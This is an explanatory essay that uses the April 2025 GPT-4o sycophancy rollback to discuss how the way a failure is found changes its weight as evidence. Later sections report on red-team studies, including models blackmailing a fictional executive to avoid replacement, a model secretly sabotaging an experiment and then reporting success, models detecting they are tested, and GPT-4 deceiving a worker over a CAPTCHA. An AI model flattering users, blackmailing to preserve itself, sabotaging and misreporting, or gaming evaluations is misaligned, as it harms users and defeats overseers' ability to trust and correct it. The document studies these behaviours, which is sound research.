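# The GPT-4o sycophancy rollback of April 2025 as evidence: a failure many users met without looking for it

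## What happened to ChatGPT in April 2025

ChatGPT is a chatbot made by the American company OpenAI. A large language model (a program that has learned to produce text from a vast number of examples) writes its replies. In April 2025 the default model was GPT-4o. OpenAI had added it to ChatGPT in May 2024 and kept revising it under the same name, with five major updates to its personality and helpfulness in about a year. The version that reached users on 24 and 25 April (the "April update") flattered them so freely that OpenAI withdrew it within days.

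The fault is usually called sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter, agree with or validate users regardless of merit. A model that praises a good poem is still sycophantic if it would have praised the poem however bad it was, so a single gushing reply can be hard to judge on its own.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a short post of 29 April, announced the withdrawal and admitted the fault. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) followed on 2 May with a chronology and a description of how the company trains and checks its models. There are other witnesses to what users saw, but most of what outsiders know about what happened inside OpenAI comes from these two posts, so it depends on the word of the company that made the mistake.

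### From rollout to rollback

OpenAI rolled out the April update over Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April. It expected users to find the change fairly subtle and did little to announce it. The Friday entry in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* mentioned better timing in saving memories (notes about a user that ChatGPT carries from one conversation to the next), stronger problem-solving in science and mathematics, and "subtle changes to the way it responds", but nothing that would have led readers to expect flattery.

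Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, conceded part of the problem almost at once. By Saturday, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025), he had praised the new version's intelligence and personality but admitted that it "glazes too much", slang for heaping praise on someone. In a blunter later post, quoted at length in Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025), he wrote that "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" had made the personality "too sycophant-y and annoying". He blamed more than one update, so he evidently thought the drift had begun before 24 April, and the older version that users got back was probably somewhat sycophantic too. OpenAI claimed only that it was "more balanced".

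OpenAI spent the weekend watching early usage and feedback. It later wrote that by Sunday 27 April the model's behaviour clearly "wasn't meeting our expectations". Late that night, the company changed the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the developer places before the conversation and that the user normally never sees.

OpenAI did not publish the old or the new prompt, but Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about language models, obtained both from someone who had gotten ChatGPT to reveal them. The old prompt told the model to match the user's "vibe" and tone. The new one told it to be direct and to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". An OpenAI employee at first presented the old wording as the cause of the problem. Willison adds that the company later confirmed that the "vibe" phrase was not the cause and that the new prompt was a stopgap.

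The new system prompt could only be a stopgap. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, stresses that OpenAI had shipped a new set of weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how a model responds to any text, including instructions. A new system prompt doesn't change the weights, so OpenAI had to restore the previous model to remove the April update. It began doing so on Monday 28 April. The rollback took around 24 hours, which OpenAI attributed to keeping the service stable. Free users got the older version first, and paying users got it during Tuesday 29 April.

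The length of the episode depends on when one counts it as starting and ending. Lambert puts it at about three and a half days, but a paying user who was among the first to get the update on Thursday and among the last to lose it on Tuesday would have had it for roughly five. After the rollback, ChatGPT's users could no longer send new messages to the April update, and the screenshots they had saved became a large part of the public record.

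OpenAI continued to offer other versions of GPT-4o until it retired the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, citing a Wall Street Journal report, counts at least 13 lawsuits over alleged harm from GPT-4o. Those lawsuits concern much more than the few days in April.

### What users saw

Complaints grew over the first weekend as people posted screenshots of replies that praised them far more than their messages warranted. One user told ChatGPT that a vase they were discussing reminded him of a picture by the Czech photographer Josef Sudek. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, the model replied, "You're an absolute bloodhound of beauty," and told him that most people would never think to connect the two.

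This is an ordinary prompt, meaning one that a user sends for their own purposes and not to provoke a failure. The man was talking about a vase. The reply is also harmless, and on its own it might seem merely enthusiastic. Such replies became a scandal because ChatGPT seemed to give them whatever the user wrote. Gerken reported for the BBC, in *Update that made ChatGPT 'dangerously' sycophantic pulled*, that it heaped praise on users "regardless of what they said". Their messages ranged from small talk to outrageous made-up stories and, more worryingly, decisions about medication.

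OpenAI described the fault more broadly in its second post than in its first. On 29 April it called the update "overly flattering or agreeable" and its replies "overly supportive but disingenuous", which makes the fault sound like a matter of manners. On 2 May it wrote that the model had aimed to please by validating doubts, fuelling anger, urging impulsive actions and reinforcing negative emotions as well as by flattering, and it connected this with mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour. The second description is more informative because it covers cases in which the user gets no compliment. Telling someone who is furious with a colleague that the fury is justified is the same fault as flattery, because both replies repeat the user's own view or mood and add approval.

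Flattery of this sort matters more when people want advice about their lives than when they want help with a spreadsheet. OpenAI acknowledged that many users had come to rely on ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, far more than a year earlier, and that it had not made this use a priority.

OpenAI also said that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. It did not disclose how many of them used the April update before it was rolled back, or how many of the update's replies were sycophantic.

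### How OpenAI trains a chat model

A model like GPT-4o first learns to continue text of every kind, in a stage called pre-training. The resulting base model can write fluently but has no settled way of answering people. It develops one in a further stage called post-training, which OpenAI describes as having two steps. Each major update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT involved a new round of post-training.

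The first is supervised fine-tuning. The company collects a broad set of prompts with ideal responses, some written by people and some by existing models, and trains the model to produce responses like them. The second is reinforcement learning. The model writes several responses to each of many prompts, and a scoring procedure rates them. The training program then repeatedly adjusts the weights to make responses like the high-scoring ones more likely and responses like the low-scoring ones less likely.

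A score used this way is a reward signal, and OpenAI uses several together. It wants to reward qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with its written rules and whether users like the answer. These can conflict, so how OpenAI weights the signals matters as much as which ones it chooses.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a candid response to a weak business plan scores 0.8 for correctness and 0.4 for user liking, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If correctness carries 80 per cent of the weight, the candid response wins by 0.72 to 0.66. If the two signals count equally, the flattering response wins by 0.75 to 0.60. Neither response has changed, and nobody has told the model to flatter. (OpenAI has described its signals only in general terms, without weights or a formula, so the sum shows the principle and nothing about the real figures.)

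ChatGPT users can rate a response with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Clicking takes little effort and happens within moments of reading, so the ratings are plentiful and reflect first reactions. The April update added a reward signal based on these ratings, and OpenAI believes this contributed to the model's flattery.

### The rule against sycophancy

OpenAI's written rules for how its models should behave are in a public document, the Model Spec. The company uses it in training, and its staff consider it when they test a new version. One edition is dated 11 April, two weeks before the rollout (OpenAI, 2025). In a section headed "Don't be sycophantic", OpenAI writes that the model is there to help people, not to "flatter them or agree with them all the time".

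The section treats two kinds of question separately. When a question has a factual answer, the facts the model gives should stay the same however the user phrases the question, and the model should not change its position merely because the user has stated one. When a question calls for judgement, such as a request for a critique of the user's work, the model should behave like "a firm sounding board" and not like "a sponge that doles out praise".

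The examples in the Model Spec show how strict its standard is. In one, a user asks for an opinion on a haiku about eating fast food in a hotel room, and the poem does not follow the traditional five-seven-five syllable pattern. One sample response is warm and specific about the imagery but doesn't mention the syllable count. The Model Spec marks it as a violation because of that omission, though most people would call the response kind. Elsewhere, the document rules out even white lies.

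The rule is a default that a user or developer can override with an explicit instruction, so the model may give only praise to a person who asks for it. The man with the vase had not asked for that. The April update was therefore misbehaving by OpenAI's own published standard, and we can say so without settling how much warmth is too much in a chatbot. This makes the episode more useful as evidence, since complaints about a model's tone can easily be complaints about taste.

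The document does not show that OpenAI's models had ever fully met the standard. OpenAI writes in the introduction that "production models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". María Victoria Carro, a research director at a University of Buenos Aires laboratory, told CNN (2025) that "all current models display some degree of sycophantic behavior". OpenAI said the April update had made GPT-4o "noticeably more sycophantic", so users encountered a sudden increase in a known fault.

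### How OpenAI checks an update before release

OpenAI explained in its second post that a new version goes through several kinds of check between training and release. Offline evaluations, done before any user is involved, measure how well the model responds to prepared sets of prompts in areas such as mathematics, coding and conversation. In spot checks, which staff call "vibe checks", experienced employees talk to the model and report their impressions. Safety evaluations, which can block a launch, mostly test for harm that a malicious user could do with the model's help, but also cover its answers in high-stakes situations such as questions about suicide.

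The last step is an A/B test, in which a small number of users get the new version and the company compares their reactions with those of people still on the old one. It looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two responses people prefer when shown both side by side, and how much they use the product. The April update did well enough for OpenAI to release it, although some of the expert testers had felt that something was slightly off.

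OpenAI also uses red teaming for its most advanced models and for products that bring new risks. Red-teamers are people whose job is to make a model fail, so they invent scenarios, rephrase requests and test weak points repeatedly. Much of what the public hears about alarming behaviour in AI models comes from this kind of work, at OpenAI and elsewhere. Readers of such a finding have reason to ask how many attempts came before it.

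Within a weekend, people ran into the sycophancy of the April GPT-4o update while using ChatGPT. They had no training in testing, had not been told to look for faults, and were not trying to make the model fail. Do we learn more about a model from a failure like this than from one that took a long search to find, or do we learn something different?

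## Why the way a failure is found changes what it shows

A genuine screenshot of a chatbot flattering someone proves an existence claim, that the model can behave this way at least once. The complaints about the April update amounted to a frequency claim, which is a claim about how often a model behaves in some way over a stated set of prompts. People said that ChatGPT flattered them repeatedly, whatever they wrote. A single screenshot can be strong evidence for that or almost none, depending on how its owner obtained it, and we can't tell that from the screenshot alone.

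### One failure and two hypotheses

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly evidence favours one hypothesis over another. It is the probability of the evidence if the first hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the second is true. A ratio of 1 means the evidence was equally probable either way, so it favours neither. We multiply the odds we gave before seeing the evidence by this ratio to get the odds we should give afterwards.

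Suppose there are two hypotheses about an invented model. Under "frequent", it flatters in response to 30 per cent of ordinary prompts. Under "rare", it does so for 1 in 10,000. A user chooses one ordinary prompt in advance, sends it once and gets flattery. The probability of this was 0.3 under "frequent" and 0.0001 under "rare", so the reply favours "frequent" by 3,000 to 1. Someone who initially thought "rare" was 1,000 times as likely as "frequent" should now think "frequent" is three times as likely as "rare".

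We can learn that much from one reply only if the user settled on the prompt beforehand and would have reported a sensible answer as readily as a silly one.

### How many attempts came first

Now suppose the report comes from a professional tester. We need to know the search effort, meaning how many prompts, scenarios or attempts the tester tried before reporting a failure. We also need the denominator, meaning the number of attempts the reported failures are counted against. These are often the same number, but a tester might try 1,000 scenarios with 100 prompts each and report only that the model failed 5 times out of 100 in the worst one. The denominator of 100 is accurate for that scenario, but the search effort was 100,000 prompts.

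If each attempt fails with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that none of n attempts fails is (1 − p)^n, and the chance that at least one fails is 1 − (1 − p)^n. The table applies this to the invented model, for a tester who makes a set number of attempts and reports only that at least one failed.

| Attempts | Chance of a failure under "frequent" | Chance of a failure under "rare" | Likelihood ratio |
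|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 0.01% | 3,000 |
| 10 | 97% | 0.1% | 972 |
| 100 | almost 100% | 1% | 100 |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 9.5% | 10.5 |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 63% | 1.6 |
| 100,000 | almost 100% | 99.995% | 1.0 |

After 100,000 attempts, a failure was almost certain under both hypotheses, so the report doesn't help us choose between them. Roughly, finding at least one failure in n attempts is evidence against failure rates well below 1 in n, but it doesn't help us distinguish between rates well above that.

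Testers who search deliberately follow up whatever looks promising instead of sending the same sort of prompt 100,000 times, so they usually find a failure sooner than the formula implies. Their prompts also stop resembling ordinary ones, so their success rate is a poor guide to how often other users will meet the failure.

The same find still counts heavily against the hypothesis that the model never flatters. If "never" means that p is exactly zero, a single genuine failure refutes it. If "never" means something like once in a billion prompts, a search of 100,000 attempts would have had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a failure, so the find favours "rare" over "never" by about 10,000 to 1.

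How much a failure found by adversarial testing matters therefore depends on what people already believed and how bad the failure is. One genuine instance of a model explaining how to make a nerve agent would be alarming, however many attempts it took to produce. But flattery was already a known fault, so few people can have thought that GPT-4o never flattered anyone, and the open question in April was how often it did.

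### Fishing nets and firing squads

The astrophysicist Arthur Eddington gave the standard illustration of how a method of collection can shape a finding. In *The Philosophy of Physical Science* (1939), he imagined a scientist who studies sea life by casting a net and concludes from his catch that no sea creature is less than two inches long and that all sea creatures have gills. If smaller creatures slip through the mesh, the catch is no evidence of how small sea creatures can be, but it is still good evidence that creatures with gills exist.

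Philosophers have since turned the story into a problem about likelihoods. *Selection Biases in Likelihood Arguments* (Kotzen 2012) discusses a version in which a pond holds either mostly large fish or mostly small ones, and someone nets a large fish. The catch would be evidence for mostly large fish if the net could also hold small ones, but its holes are too big. The philosopher Elliott Sober would have us calculate the probability of the catch under each hypothesis, assuming that this net is used. A large fish was certain under both, so the ratio is 1 and the catch favors neither. A search of 100,000 attempts is similar, because it will find a failure whether failures are common or quite rare.

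Sober used this reasoning against the argument that a universe fit for life points to a designer. Observers could not have found themselves in any other kind of universe, so in his view the observation favours neither side. Weisberg (2005), in *Firing squads and fine-tuning*, replied that Sober's view would also rule out plainly sound inferences. Kotzen tells the story behind the paper's title. A prisoner survives a firing squad whose members either missed on purpose or fired at random. His survival is surely evidence that they missed on purpose. Yet if he takes it as given that he is alive to observe anything, his survival was certain on both hypotheses and so is not evidence for either.

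People make a similar mistake when they dismiss every failure that red-teamers find because red-teamers always find something. They take it as given that the search succeeded, then point out that a successful search must have found a failure. By that reasoning, no failure could count against any claim about a model, including the claim that it never fails.

Kotzen's remedy is to treat facts about how an observation was made as further evidence, and so to ask how probable the net and the catch were together. This often gives the same answer as Sober's method, but it differs when the choice of net depends on what is in the pond. Kotzen imagines a research assistant who knows which fish are in the majority and hands over the large-holed net only if most of them are large. Being handed that net is then evidence that most of the fish are large.

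Search effort can also be evidence. Suppose our tester sends ordinary prompts until one fails and then stops, so the length of the search depends on how often the model fails. A failure on the first prompt favours "frequent" by 3,000 to 1, as before. If nine good replies come first, the ratio falls to about 121 to 1. A first failure on the twenty-fourth prompt slightly favours "rare", and each further good reply before the failure strengthens that evidence.

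The ratio of 1 in the last row of the table applies when the tester reports only that at least one of 100,000 attempts failed, which barely helps distinguish "rare" from "frequent". If the tester adds that the other 99,999 replies were fine, the evidence for "rare" becomes overwhelming, because about 30,000 of them should have failed under "frequent".

### What the reporter leaves out

Most reports of chatbot failures don't include that extra sentence. Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, shows how much it can matter in his essay *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (2007). In his example, a coin is equally likely to be biased two-thirds towards heads or two-thirds towards tails. Someone flips it ten times and truthfully announces that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads.

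The same announcement can support opposite conclusions, depending on how the speaker chose which flips to report. If the speaker had planned to report those three flips whatever happened, each head doubles the odds that the coin is biased towards heads, bringing them to 8 to 1 in favour. If the speaker reports every head and nothing else, we can infer that the other seven flips were tails. Each tail halves the odds, so the ten flips together leave them at 1 to 16, which is strong evidence for the opposite conclusion.

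Yudkowsky advises taking into account the rule a speaker follows in deciding what to announce, as well as what the announcement means. Few people share screenshots of a chatbot giving measured criticism, and a flattering reply from someone who posts only the ridiculous ones is weaker evidence of sycophancy than the same reply from someone who had promised to post the next answer, whatever it was.

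In a comment under the essay, Yudkowsky describes a salesman who says only true things but picks the ones that help him. Each favourable fact should raise our confidence a little. When he stops, our confidence should drop sharply, because we have learnt that he had nothing more to offer. Similarly, if a red team publishes what it describes as its three worst transcripts, we may infer that it found nothing worse.

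A selected transcript is still evidence, because it records something the model did. To weigh it, we have to work out how likely we were to see it under each hypothesis, given who selected it and how. Yudkowsky warns against saying "That argument was filtered, therefore I can ignore it", since anyone can say that about any fact they dislike.

### Why should the finder's intentions matter?

A serious objection to this is that knowing what the sender hoped for shouldn't change how we read a transcript. A transcript contains a prompt and a reply. The model received the same text whether the sender was a bored user or a red-teamer on the hundred-thousandth attempt, so the sender's intentions couldn't have changed the reply.

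The objection rests on the likelihood principle, which holds that, once we have settled on a statistical model, a likelihood ratio captures all the evidence the data provide about the hypotheses. Yudkowsky defends this view in *Beautiful Probability* with an example from the physicist E. T. Jaynes. Two medical researchers test the same treatment. One decides in advance to stop after 100 patients. The other, whose reputation depends on the treatment working, will continue until the data show a cure rate definitely above 60 per cent. Both happen to stop at 100 patients with 70 cures. Yudkowsky argues that we should draw the same conclusion from each, because a researcher's private thoughts don't affect how patients respond.

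This consequence is known as the stopping rule principle. *Statistical Inference Lecture Two* (Shaw, 2022) calls it "nothing short of revolutionary" if accepted, and an example in *The Stopping Rule Principle and Confirmational Reliability* (Fletcher, 2023) shows why. Two biologists sample fruit flies to test whether white eyes and red eyes are equally common. Each catches nine white-eyed flies and three red-eyed ones. One had planned to stop after twelve flies, and the other after the third red-eyed fly.

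Classical statisticians ask how probable a result at least this extreme would be if the colours were equally common. The probability is about 0.07 under the first plan and 0.03 under the second, so at the customary threshold of 0.05 only the second biologist may reject equality. The probabilities differ because they include results that didn't occur, and the two plans allow different ones. A likelihood ratio uses only the probability of the actual catch. If a fraction θ of the flies have white eyes, that probability is θ^9 × (1 − θ)^3 multiplied by a constant, which is 220 under the first plan and 55 under the second. The constant cancels when we divide the probability for one value of θ by the probability for another, so the ratio is the same under both plans.

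Many philosophers of statistics reject that result. In *"Intentions" is the new code word for "error probabilities"*, Mayo (2015) asks where the information about "trying and trying again" has gone if only likelihoods count. Fletcher argues that anyone who accepts the principle must treat two experiments as equally good evidence even when one was far more likely to support a false hypothesis.

We don't have to settle that dispute to answer the objection about transcripts. Our evidence is that a certain procedure produced a certain report, and the probability of that depends on which attempts the reporter left out. Defenders of the likelihood principle can accept this. Both of Jaynes's researchers reported every patient. A reader commenting on *Beautiful Probability* imagined a third researcher, who treats 100 patients, publishes if more than 60 recover, and otherwise discards the results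 and starts again with the same treatment. His paper might also report 70 cures out of 100, but it would deserve much less trust because his intentions determined which patients we would hear about.

So the objection holds when testers publish all their attempts. Suppose two testers, one hoping to embarrass the company and the other to reassure its customers, send our invented model the same 100,000 ordinary prompts. Both publish complete logs, which show the same ten flattering replies. We should draw the same conclusion from both logs, and ten failures in 100,000 is exactly the rate we would expect if failures are "rare". The likelihood principle implies that our conclusion should stay the same even if one tester had planned to stop at the tenth failure.

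Persistence is also unlikely to mislead us if the two hypotheses are fixed in advance and the tester must disclose every result. However long the tester keeps going, the chance of ever reaching a likelihood ratio of 1,000 to 1 in favour of the false hypothesis is at most 1 in 1,000. The risk is greater when the tester may choose the hypothesis after seeing the data or hide results that don't fit.

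If the testers had written their prompts to elicit flattery, even a complete log would show how often the model flatters users when prompted to, not how often it does so in ordinary use. But readers could see from the prompts that they were designed to elicit flattery, without guessing at anyone's motives.

### Why the ratios are never as large as they look

The figure of 3,000 to 1 depends on the report being true. If we also treat every further report as independent evidence, the ratios quickly become absurd. Failures on two prompts fixed in advance give 9 million to 1, and failures on three give 27 billion to 1.

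Reports can be wrong. Someone may have edited the screenshot as a joke, or told the model to gush earlier in the conversation and cropped that part out. Suppose that for 1 prompt in 100 the report shows flattery regardless of how the model behaves. The probability of a reported failure is then about 0.307 under "frequent" and 0.0101 under "rare", and the ratio falls from 3,000 to about 30, because if "rare" is true, a false report is a hundred times more likely than a genuine failure. The report is also weaker evidence against "never". If there is a 1 per cent chance that such a report would appear even though the model never fails, the likelihood ratio for any rival over "never" can't exceed 100 to 1.

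If their errors were independent, two reports would give about 900 to 1, and three about 28,000 to 1. But errors are often shared. Ten posts may be copies of one doctored image, or ten testers may have used the same faulty set-up.

Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, calculate how unanimous evidence weakens when a hidden fault could affect all of it. In their example of a police line-up, each witness picks out the suspect 52 per cent of the time if he is guilty and about 13 per cent of the time if he is innocent. They then allow a 1 per cent chance that the line-up is biased, in which case each witness picks him 90 per cent of the time, guilty or not. Starting from even odds, no number of unanimous witnesses can then make us 95 per cent sure that he is guilty. Even if only one line-up in 10,000 is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence than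 three. They see the same caution in ancient Jewish law, under which a defendant went free if all the judges condemned him.

The invented model behaves in the same way. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance of a common fault that makes every report show flattery, and that the reports are otherwise accurate. If one fixed prompt fails, that favours "frequent" by 30 to 1. Two failures favour it by 10 to 1, three by less than 4 to 1, and ten hardly at all. The evidence weakens because "frequent" means a failure rate of 30 per cent. Even at that rate, the chance of ten failures in a row is 1 in 170,000, so a common fault explains them far better.

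Three failures and seven sensible replies would be much more convincing. A fault that makes every report show flattery couldn't have produced the sensible replies, and three failures in ten is what "frequent" predicts. Even if 1 report in 100 is independently false, this record favours "frequent" by about 2,300 to 1.

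## Failures found by deliberate search

The tester in those examples sent ordinary prompts and waited for one to fail. Professional testers also use other methods, so a report that "testers had to search for it" can describe very different activities.

People searching for failures may try many wordings of a prompt and keep the ones that produce a failure. They may construct an unusual scenario, with a fictional company, its emails and a job for the model, and rewrite it until the model misbehaves. Or they may send the same prompt repeatedly. A chatbot's output is partly random, so a prompt that gets 99 refusals can get a harmful answer on the hundredth try.

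If testers tried many prompts, we need to know how much they searched to interpret the failures they found. Sampling one prompt repeatedly shows how often that prompt fails, but not how often others do. Testing a constructed scenario doesn't show how often similar situations occur outside the test. Many studies combine these methods, so one headline percentage can combine results from two kinds of search.

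### A scenario built to produce blackmail

The best-known constructed scenario comes from *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), by Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI and makes the Claude models. Anthropic's researchers had a model act as an email assistant at a fictional company, where it could send messages without human approval. In the main version, the system prompt told the model to promote American interests, and no instruction mentioned blackmail. The emails revealed that the company was abandoning that goal, that an executive called Kyle was about to replace the model, and that Kyle was having an affair.

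The researchers ran this text 100 times on each of 16 models from several companies. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each tried to blackmail Kyle in 96 runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in 80, and GPT-4o, the model family behind the April update, in 15. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick never did so with this text, but it did in 12 per cent of runs after a small addition to the prompt.

For this one text, the evidence is solid. If Opus 4's true rate were 90 per cent, a result of 96 or more out of 100 would occur only about once in 40 attempts.

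The researchers repeatedly rewrote their prompts to make misbehaviour more likely in two Claude models, Sonnet 3.6 and Opus 4, and made the honest ways of saving the model's goal look hopeless. Anthropic reports the 100 runs but not how many drafts came before them, so the amount of searching is unknown.

Anthropic also ran a control version with no threat to the model and no conflict over goals, and none of the 16 models blackmailed anyone. The pressure therefore mattered, but unprompted blackmail may not be extremely rare, because zero failures in 100 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 per cent.

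An intermediate version kept the threat of replacement but removed the model's assigned goal. Opus 4 still resorted to blackmail in 86 per cent of runs, while GPT-4.1's rate fell from 80 per cent to about zero. The 80 per cent figure therefore applies to GPT-4.1 with one particular text, and we can't assume it holds even for a closely related one.

Anthropic acknowledged that it had forced the models to choose between failure and harm, and that putting the affair so close to the shutdown may have created a "Chekhov's gun" effect, in which a model uses a detail because it is in the story. It also said that it knew of no such behaviour in real deployments.

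### How later models did

According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on this evaluation, meaning it never resorted to blackmail. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) describes an outside attempt to repeat two of the scenarios on newer models from several companies. All the models clearly refused to leak confidential files to a competitor. In the blackmail scenario they refused or hedged, and some replies hit the length limit before the refusal was complete. The paper concludes that a real test would need harder and less public scenarios.

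A misbehaviour rate of zero on a well-known test is hard to interpret, because a developer can train a model for the test. Anthropic tried this by training a model on scenarios very similar to the evaluation, using only responses in which it had behaved well. Misbehaviour fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. Misbehaviour fell to 3 per cent when the researchers rewrote those responses to include reasoning about values.

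They got the same improvement with about 1/28 of the data by using very different examples, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave advice. That training also helped more on a broader audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had reached a blackmail rate near zero after training on scenarios resembling the test, but it misbehaved much more often than later models in situations far from its training.

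Models may also respond to signs that they are in a test. Anthropic counts Haiku 4.5 as the first model with a perfect score, but it had declined to give full results for these scenarios in the model's system card, the safety report published with a new model. In the passage Willison quotes, Anthropic explains that the model often said it was being evaluated, and that the company did not trust the results to represent behaviour in real extreme situations.

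Some experimental evidence supports that worry. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports that Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate rose from zero to about 7 per cent when researchers suppressed its internal representations of being tested. The improvement since 2025 looks real, but at least one model's rate of zero depended partly on its detecting the test.

### Reproducible, but only after a search

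How common the blackmail result is depends on how Opus 4 is used. Anyone who ran the scenario from the published code could have expected blackmail nearly every time, but almost nobody would have come across it by using the model to sort their email.

A failure is reproducible if it recurs when someone repeats the test. This is separate from how much searching it took to find, which depends on what testers had to do before they had a test worth repeating. A user can get a bizarre answer to an ordinary prompt, without searching for a failure, and never see it again. The blackmail result took deliberate search to find but was reproducible. The complaints about the April update were striking because, if the users were right, the flattery kept happening and they didn't have to search for it.

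The frequency of a failure in use is the share of conversations in which the relevant situation arises, multiplied by the failure rate in that situation. Suppose, with an invented figure, that one email session in 10 million resembles the Kyle scenario. At a failure rate of 96 per cent, blackmail would occur in roughly one session in 10 million. Another 10,000 runs of the scenario would help us determine whether the rate is 95 or 97 per cent, but not whether the situation arises once in 10 million sessions or once in 10 billion.

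Repeating a test corrects for luck, which matters when testers keep the most dramatic of many drafts. Suppose they write 1,000 drafts, each of which makes a model fail 5 per cent of the time, and run each draft 20 times. There is about a 92 per cent chance that at least one draft will produce five or more failures, an apparent rate of at least 25 per cent. If they ran that draft another 100 times, the model would fail in around 5 per cent of the new runs.

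Another good check is to try a scenario on models that testers did not use while writing it. The high rates for Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 can't come from tuning the text against those models, because Anthropic tuned it against two of its own. Those rates make it much less likely that the scenario exploited a quirk of Claude, but they aren't evidence that the scenario is common.

### An audit that publishes its run counts

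In their audit, Lynch and colleagues thought up situations in which an AI agent (a model that can use software tools as well as answer questions) could do harm. They simulated these with Petri, an auditing tool from Anthropic in which one AI model plays the people and software around the model under test. They then read the transcripts and picked the most compelling as case studies. To estimate how often the failures occurred, they ran the same scenario 20 times on each model and had another model, GPT-5.5, classify every transcript.

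In one scenario, the model works as a research assistant at a fictional AI laboratory, where the project leader has overruled its objection to an experiment. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs, 11 of them secretly. In the run chosen as the case study, it made the experiment's key step do nothing and then reported success. Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly once. The other ten models never interfered secretly in a total of 200 runs, but all ten sometimes interfered openly. Claude Opus 4.6 interfered openly in 13 of 20 runs.

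Twenty runs is a small sample. By the interval method the researchers use, a model that intervened secretly in 11 of 20 runs could have a true rate anywhere between about 34 and 74 per cent, and a model that never did so could have a rate as high as 16 per cent. Lynch and colleagues say that 20 runs can show that a behaviour recurs in a model but can't support a ranking of models.

A ranking would also be unfair because the researchers developed this scenario mainly against Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A low score for another company's model may only mean that nobody looked for the version of the story that model is vulnerable to. The wording of a scenario can matter a great deal even for one model. In a scenario about an AI company misreporting a safety result, Opus 4.5 never sent confidential material outside the company in 20 runs, but it had done so in earlier drafts that gave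 a human go-between a more active part.

A broader audit covers more situations but tests each one less thoroughly. According to *Automated Behavioral Audit*, an outside summary of Anthropic's method, the company's main audit runs 2,300 sessions per model from about 1,150 handwritten scenarios. That is about two sessions per scenario, although the investigating model can rewind and try again within a session.

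A broad search can also turn up failures that are not rare. After a 2025 audit of its own and OpenAI's models, Anthropic said it was somewhat concerned about potential harm from misuse and sycophancy in every model except OpenAI's o3. The auditors were deliberately looking for problems, but users had already complained about one of those they found, sycophancy. The fact that testers searched for a failure therefore doesn't show that a search was needed to find it.

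### From a small test to a large deployment

Before releasing a model, developers want to know which rare failures will appear once it has answered millions of prompts. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict this from tests in which the failure may never have occurred.

A prompt that gets a safe answer today may have a small chance of getting a harmful one tomorrow. The researchers call this chance the prompt's elicitation probability. One way to estimate it is to send the same prompt hundreds of times and count the failures. In most of their experiments, they used a method that takes less computation, which was to calculate the probability of a particular harmful answer or keyword from the probabilities the model assigns to each word.

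Most prompts have tiny elicitation probabilities, so much of the danger lies in the few worst ones. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n reaches or exceeds. Jones and colleagues find that, for large n, it approximately follows

−log Q(n) = C × n^(−k),

where C and k are constants. They estimate both from the ten highest elicitation probabilities in a test and then use the formula for values of n far larger than the test.

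Suppose, with invented numbers, that in a test of 1,000 prompts, one prompt in 100 has at least a 1 in 1,000 (10^(−3)) chance of producing a harmful answer, and one in 1,000 has at least a 1 in 100 (10^(−2)) chance. Between these two levels, prompts become ten times rarer and the exponent shrinks by a third, from −3 to −2. If that pattern continues, one prompt in 10,000 will have at least a 4.6 per cent chance, and one in 100,000 at least a 13 per cent chance. A deployment with 100,000 prompts would therefore probably include one far more dangerous than any in the test.

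To check such forecasts, the researchers had a model write large sets of prompts asking for dangerous chemical or biological information. They used 900 prompts to predict the elicitation probability of the worst prompt among 90,000. The prediction was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86 per cent of these forecasts, and in 72 per cent across a wider range of test and deployment sizes. A factor of ten is a wide margin, but a simpler statistical method did worse. It underestimated the probability 72 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the researchers' method.

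The method requires test prompts from the same distribution as the prompts the model will get after release. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when the two distributions differ, and their simulated deployments were at most 1,000 times larger than the tests. So the method can forecast from a small sample of realistic prompts, but not from a scenario that a tester has spent weeks refining. Jones and colleagues warn that deliberate optimisation can find failures "too rare to ever come up in practice". It can also miss common failures if testers search in the wrong place.

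### The dispute over contrived tests

Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, make the most sustained case against relying on constructed scenarios. They work at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. They compare research on "scheming" (a model's covert and strategic pursuit of goals that people don't want it to have) with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes.

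Those attempts produced wonderful anecdotes, such as a chimpanzee called Washoe signing "water bird" when she first saw a swan. But the researchers had not worked out how often such combinations would occur by chance. The psychologist Herbert Terrace later recorded his own chimpanzee's exchanges with its trainers and counted the signs. He found that the trainers had unconsciously prompted the animal, and that much of what had looked like language was repeated begging for food.

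Summerfield and colleagues see similar habits in AI research. They cite a famous story in which GPT-4 deceived a worker on an odd-jobs website into solving a CAPTCHA. Retellings often omit that a researcher had suggested the website and did the browsing. The full prompts and transcript are not public, so outsiders can't tell how much encouragement the model had.

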